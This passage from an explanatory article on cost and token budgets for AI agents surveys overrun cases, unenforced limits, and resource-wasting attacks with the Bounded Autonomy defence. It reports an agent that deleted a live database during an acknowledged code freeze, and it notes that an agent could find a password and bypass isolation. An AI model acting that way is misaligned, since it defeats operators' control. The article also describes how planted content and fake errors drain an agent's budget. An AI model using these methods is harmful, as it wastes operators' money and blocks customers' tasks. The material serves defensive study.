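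The classifier's two stages show the same trade-off. The first, a fast filter, misses 6.6 percent of the real dangerous actions and flags 8.5 percent of harmless ones. The second re-examines the flagged actions, which reduces false alarms to 0.4 percent but raises misses to 17 percent.

A poor choice of judge can also cause unnecessary halts. When Wu and colleagues let the agent's own model act as the judge, attacks still succeeded only 0.1 percent of the time, but the share of target tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 96.9 to 92.9 percent. Nearly all the additional failures happened because the judge halted the agent too early.

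With a permanent counter, every false alarm brings the agent closer to being stopped. LoopHarness also has a risk score that stops fading once the agent breaks certain rules, and an attacker can trigger this. In a test of this attack, the agent never completed its full list of tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that the system needs a secure way for an authorized person to clear the score.

The same applies to the error counter, but every reset gives the agent a new allowance of errors. After R resets, the limit on visible errors is (R + 1)(B + m − 1), or 12 for two resets with B = 3 and m = 2. The operator therefore also has to limit the number of resets. Someone has to be available to decide on each reset, or the agent's customers will be left waiting after every false alarm.

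## How budgets fail in deployed agents

A limit protects a deployed agent only if somebody has set it, the running program enforces it, and the proof's assumptions hold. Each of these conditions has failed in practice. Even when a limit works, an attacker can stop the agent's work by making it use up its budget.

### A catalogue of 63 overruns

*Token Budgets* collects 63 confirmed cases in which agents used more tokens or money than their users intended. The cases come from 21 GitHub projects and date from 2023 to April 2026.

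A project qualified if it had at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks from users) and either offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway costs. A search of these projects' bug reports for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway" produced 167 candidates, of which 110 are in the catalogue. These are the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 reports in which maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken limit, 14 requests for a budget feature, and 5 borderline cases.

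The catalogue sorts all 110 entries by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that the software doesn't report properly | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget setting | 12 | 6 |
| Parallel delegation to sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that never reach the provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

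A loop that retries a failed step may cost only a few cents per attempt but thousands of dollars before anyone checks it. In one report about growing context, a single call to an auxiliary model, which observed the agent, used up to 2 million tokens. The delegation cases involve the same race condition as the parallel-spending experiment, where several sub-agents checked one balance before any of them recorded its spending.

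Two people independently labelled the entries as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements or feature requests, and agreed on 101 of 113 ratings. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.84. For the mechanisms, kappa was only 0.44, so the counts in the table are rough. The raters didn't score the division into 63 confirmed cases and 47 others, so their high agreement on the labels doesn't directly support the number 63.

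One user reported losing about 2,150 dollars, the largest loss in the catalogue. Another spent 235 dollars on Claude Code in four days. The 47,000-dollar bill from the first section isn't in the catalogue, which covers only public bug reports in English. Maintainers often fixed a bug within a day or two of the report, but *Token Budgets* found no case where the fix came before a user had paid.

The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independently developed projects. It can't show how often they happen, because its projects and reports were chosen partly because they mentioned the problem, and nobody counted the runs that stayed within budget. A separate check of 20 popular agent projects, chosen without searching for the problem, found possible cases in 12, but only one person assessed those cases.

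A whole organisation can overrun its budget too. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a May 2026 Forbes article reporting that Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months. This can happen without any single run going wrong, because a limit on each run doesn't limit the number of runs. An organisation therefore also needs a cap on total spending.

### Limits that nothing enforced

A limit can appear in a configuration file and have no effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues report six such cases in their own work. They don't list all six, but they describe several in detail.

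In one case, an attempt with a 120-second time limit ran for over 300 seconds because the software had no code to stop a running attempt. All 69 loops in their catalogue declared a time limit. The software validated the limit, displayed it before each run and recorded it afterwards, so everything an operator could inspect looked right.

Another limit that failed was the rule that ends a loop after several attempts in a row change nothing. To detect changes, the software compared the agent's files with a copy it had made at the start and never updated. Once any attempt had changed a file, every later attempt seemed to have changed something too, so the rule could no longer end the loop. The fault affected every agent that ran as a separate process, because six parts of the software each had a copy of the faulty code.

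An instruction to the agent can fail in the same way. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an incident from July 2025 in which an agent reportedly deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the system. The agent had acknowledged the instruction, but no software enforced it.

Developers can find such gaps by deleting the code that enforces a limit and checking whether any test fails. When the researchers removed the code that enforces the time limit, a test with a 2-second limit ran for 60.1 seconds and failed, as it should. They also undid twelve other repairs, one at a time, and tests caught eleven. The twelfth had changed the code in two places, only one of which had a test.

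### A count that a restart erases

In the example with the lookup, the refund and the letter, a harness that kept its count of restarts only in memory would allow two more restarts, and up to 24 more attempts, after each crash. With repeated crashes, the total would have no limit.

Bhardwaj and colleagues demonstrated this danger in testing rather than discovering it through a field incident. Once they removed the safeguard, the test never finished. A hung test is easy to mistake for one running on a slow computer, so they recommend giving every test of this kind a deadline and recording a missed deadline as a separate result.

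They thought of this test only when they wrote out the procedure that their termination proof describes. The procedure had three essential conditions, and the earlier tests covered only one. The code met the other two, but a later change could have broken either without anyone noticing.

### Correct theorems about a different program

A theorem about a harness applies to a mathematical description of it, which the program may not match. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that nobody could alter an earlier entry in their log undetected, provided each entry contains a digest (a short code that changes if the text changes) of the previous one. The proof was correct, but the software wrote no digests through four releases, so the theorem didn't apply to its log.

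A smaller mismatch concerned the time reserved for a handoff, which the proof requires to be less than half of the time limit. For limits with an even number of seconds, the code allowed exactly half. A test expected a reserve of 30 seconds for a limit of 60, because the programmer had written it from the code instead of from the theorem. A reviewer found the error by trying many limits and checking the inequality for each. The harm was slight because the run still ended on time.

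A refinement proof like the one for PocketFlow closes much of this gap, because it connects the abstract rules to the program that developers compile and run. Without such a proof, developers can at least write a test for each condition of the theorem.

### The trusted base

Even a program that matches its proof depends on other things working as assumed. Together they form the trusted base:

| Part | What the proof assumes | How it can fail |
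|---|---|---|
| Meter | The estimate before a call is never too low | The provider changes its tokenizer |
| Provider records | The usage report covers everything the provider bills | A cancelled response arrives without its final usage report |
| Clock | Time never runs backwards | Someone sets the computer's clock back during a run |
| Storage | Counts survive a crash | The harness keeps a count only in memory |
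| Isolation | Every costly action goes through the harness | The agent finds a password and calls a service directly |
| Compiler | The compiled program behaves like the source code | The compiler introduces an error when it optimises the code |

Some of these failures are much more likely than others. Compiler errors are rare, but missing usage data occurs in practice. *Token Budgets* cites four bug reports about it for one agent framework, Pydantic AI.

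An operator can remove some assumptions. For example, operating systems provide a clock that nobody can set back. This clock typically resets when the computer reboots, so a harness that has to survive a reboot must save the elapsed time. Isolation is harder to replace, and none of the other safeguards matter without it.

Tests of the complete system give some evidence about all these parts at once. None of the 160 test runs of the *Token Budgets* software, which used real models at different levels of randomness, exceeded its cap. If the runs were independent, this rules out failure rates above about 1.9 percent with 95 percent confidence.

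### Attacks that use up resources

So far the failures have been accidents. Someone who controls part of what an agent reads, such as a web page, a database record or a tool's reply, can also waste its resources on purpose. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, study three kinds of attack:

- Content that lingers in the context costs money again at every later call, because the harness resends the history each time. A planted text of 10,000 tokens that stays for 20 calls adds 200,000 input tokens, or 1 dollar at 5 dollars per million.
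- An oversized tool result makes the next call expensive at once, and may also stay in the context.
- False error messages provoke retries that achieve nothing.

The agent may still complete its task, so an operator who checks only the results may not notice the attack until the bill arrives.

Chen and colleagues mention an attack that made queries up to 658 times as expensive. That figure is the largest increase in output tokens reported in *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on two collections of tool-use tasks in a simulator. The model with that increase wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per query under attack and 87 without it. The smallest increase was about 66-fold. The ratio depends heavily on how short the normal output is. Another model wrote more under attack, 81,830 tokens, but its increase was only 315-fold because it normally wrote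 260.

The agents still completed nearly as many tasks as usual. The model that wrote 81,830 tokens per query had a success rate of 96.2 percent, compared with 98.1 percent without the attack. The tests limited each model output to 16,384 tokens, but the attack spread the waste over many calls, so this limit didn't prevent it.

At 25 dollars per million output tokens, the 658-fold increase raises the price of the output from about a fifth of a cent to 1.43 dollars, which alone wouldn't reach the refund agent's 2-dollar cap. A cap far above the normal cost prevents disastrous spending but still allows a very large relative increase.

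### The Bounded Autonomy defence

Chen and colleagues propose a defence for systems such as customer-service agents, where the operator controls the harness and can check in a database whether a task is complete.

Before a run starts, the harness loads a fixed graph of subtasks. For a refund, these might be finding the order, checking the policy and issuing the payment. Each subtask has a list of permitted tools and a completion test that the agent can't see. The agent can plan as it likes within a subtask but can't add subtasks. The next subtask opens only when the operator's records confirm that the work it depends on is complete, regardless of what the agent or a tool reports.

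At that point the harness replaces the conversation with a short handoff with a maximum length. Fixed rules produce the handoff, so it needs no model call. Planted text is therefore much less likely to carry over from one subtask to the next.

Each subtask also gets one token budget, and retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't add another. The harness bases the budget on earlier runs without attacks, but must allow for more tokens than those runs used because each call has to reserve its worst case before it starts. For example, if a subtask makes three calls that each reserve 40 units and use 25, it uses 75 units in total. But its budget must be at least 90, because the third call has to reserve 40 after the first two have used 50.

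The method takes a high percentile of these needs across the training tasks, adjusts it by checking it against tasks the estimate left out, and adds 2 percent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no statistical guarantee for a new task. An estimate that is too low interrupts legitimate work, though it doesn't endanger the overall cap. With their settings, the adjustment needs at least 19 training tasks. One of their five test domains had only three, and they don't explain how they set its budgets.

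All model and tool calls pass through a central gateway, which uses the reservation method. The proof that a run stays within its cap is the same as the one for money, except that the unspent balance has three parts: the subtasks' accounts, the amount not yet assigned and the recovery pool.

If a provider reports that a call used more than its reservation, the gateway ends the run, because the bound no longer applies. The gateway also freezes a subtask if repeated errors, identical calls or a lack of progress exceed fixed thresholds.

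The recovery pool reserves tokens for retrying interrupted subtasks. It holds 10 percent of the whole run's token cap and allows at most three attempts per run. For each attempt, the harness builds a new context from verified records and leaves out content it has isolated as suspicious. If it is unclear whether an earlier action succeeded, the harness must check before repeating it, which prevents a second refund for the same order. Nothing refills the pool or resets the number of attempts, so an attacker who causes more interruptions can't give the agent extra tokens to waste.

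The defence needs a larger trusted base than a simple cap does. The operator has to write the task graph and the completion tests, and the database that confirms completion must be correct. The defence doesn't suit open-ended work, such as research, where nobody can list the subtasks in advance.

### Token use and task success under attack

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The comparison agent had the same task graph but no token budgets, gateway or recovery. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, the average results without an attack and under the strongest version of each attack were:

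| Condition | Tokens without the defence | Tokens with the defence | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
| Lingering content, up to four insertions | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | Not given as a number | 3 points lower |
| Up to four false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

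Without an attack, the defence had almost no effect on the average token use or success rate. A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, succeeded 86 percent of the time with the defence and 83 percent without it, and used 1.4 percent fewer tokens with it. The effect varied by domain. On telecom tasks, for example, Qwen used 9 percent more tokens with the defence, and its success rate was 3 percentage points lower.

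The defence helped most against oversized tool results, where it cut token use by 77 percent. It saved only 5 percent against false errors. It reduced token use by 23 percent under the strongest lingering-content attack but also lowered the success rate by 14 points. The results for DeepSeek were similar, again with the largest saving for oversized tool results and lower success under the strongest attacks.

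These tests don't show whether the full defence is better than a simple cap, because the comparison agent had no token budget. They also don't show which part of the defence produced the savings. The gateway limits the size of tool results as well as the number of tokens, and the size limit may explain much of the improvement against oversized results. The attacks also followed fixed patterns, but a real attacker could study the gateway's thresholds and stay just below them.

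### When the attacker wants the agent to stop

A hard cap limits what an attacker can make a run cost, but the attacker can still make the agent reach the cap before it finishes the work. Suppose an agent normally spends 60 cents processing a refund. With a $2 cap, an attacker has to waste more than $1.40 of the agent's budget to block the refund. Lowering the cap to $1 halves the possible loss, but then wasting just over 40 cents is enough.

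Reservations can make the attack even easier. In the earlier example, the refund agent had 50 cents left and needed to reserve 40 for its next call. A planted text of 40,000 tokens would raise that reservation to 60 cents. The harness would have to refuse the call, and the agent would stop with 50 cents unspent.

Caps on single runs also don't stop an attacker from starting many runs. A thousand hostile requests could cost 2,000 dollars even if every run stayed within its limit. A daily cap on the whole service would limit this loss, but one attacker could use up the day's budget and leave other customers without service. Giving each customer a separate allowance helps only if the attacker can't easily create new accounts.

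Recovery is Chen and colleagues' answer to interrupted runs. They measured its effect by switching it off, again with Qwen and averaged over all strengths of each attack:

| Attack | Success without recovery | Success with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Lingering content | 21% | 58% |
| Oversized tool result | 23% | 64% |
| False errors | 31% | 55% |

The success rate without an attack was 76 percent, and recovery regained between about half and three quarters of the successes lost to attacks. It used less than 40 percent of the tokens in the recovery pools. A new context probably explains part of the improvement, because extra tokens would be of little use to an agent whose context still contained the planted text.

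An ordinary cap would do less harm than the low success rates without recovery suggest. The subtask budgets are close to normal use, and the gateway also interrupts runs that look abnormal, so an attack easily triggers an interruption. A more generous cap would interrupt fewer runs but allow larger losses.

The test conditions also somewhat favored recovery. Recovery did best against the attack with oversized results, but that attack happened at most once per task, and the tool worked normally afterwards. An attacker who controls the tool could repeat the attack during every recovery attempt, and the run would end after three attempts. Chen and colleagues call recovery best-effort for this reason. A larger pool or more attempts would make the attack harder but would also let an attacker waste more.

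No budget can guarantee that the work gets done if an attacker controls something the agent needs. If the payment service rejects every request, the refund fails however many tokens remain. Reserving part of the budget for handing the case to a human still helps, because the case then reaches someone even if the attacker has used up the rest. But human time is also limited, and an attacker who can start thousands of runs can fill the queue of cases waiting for review.
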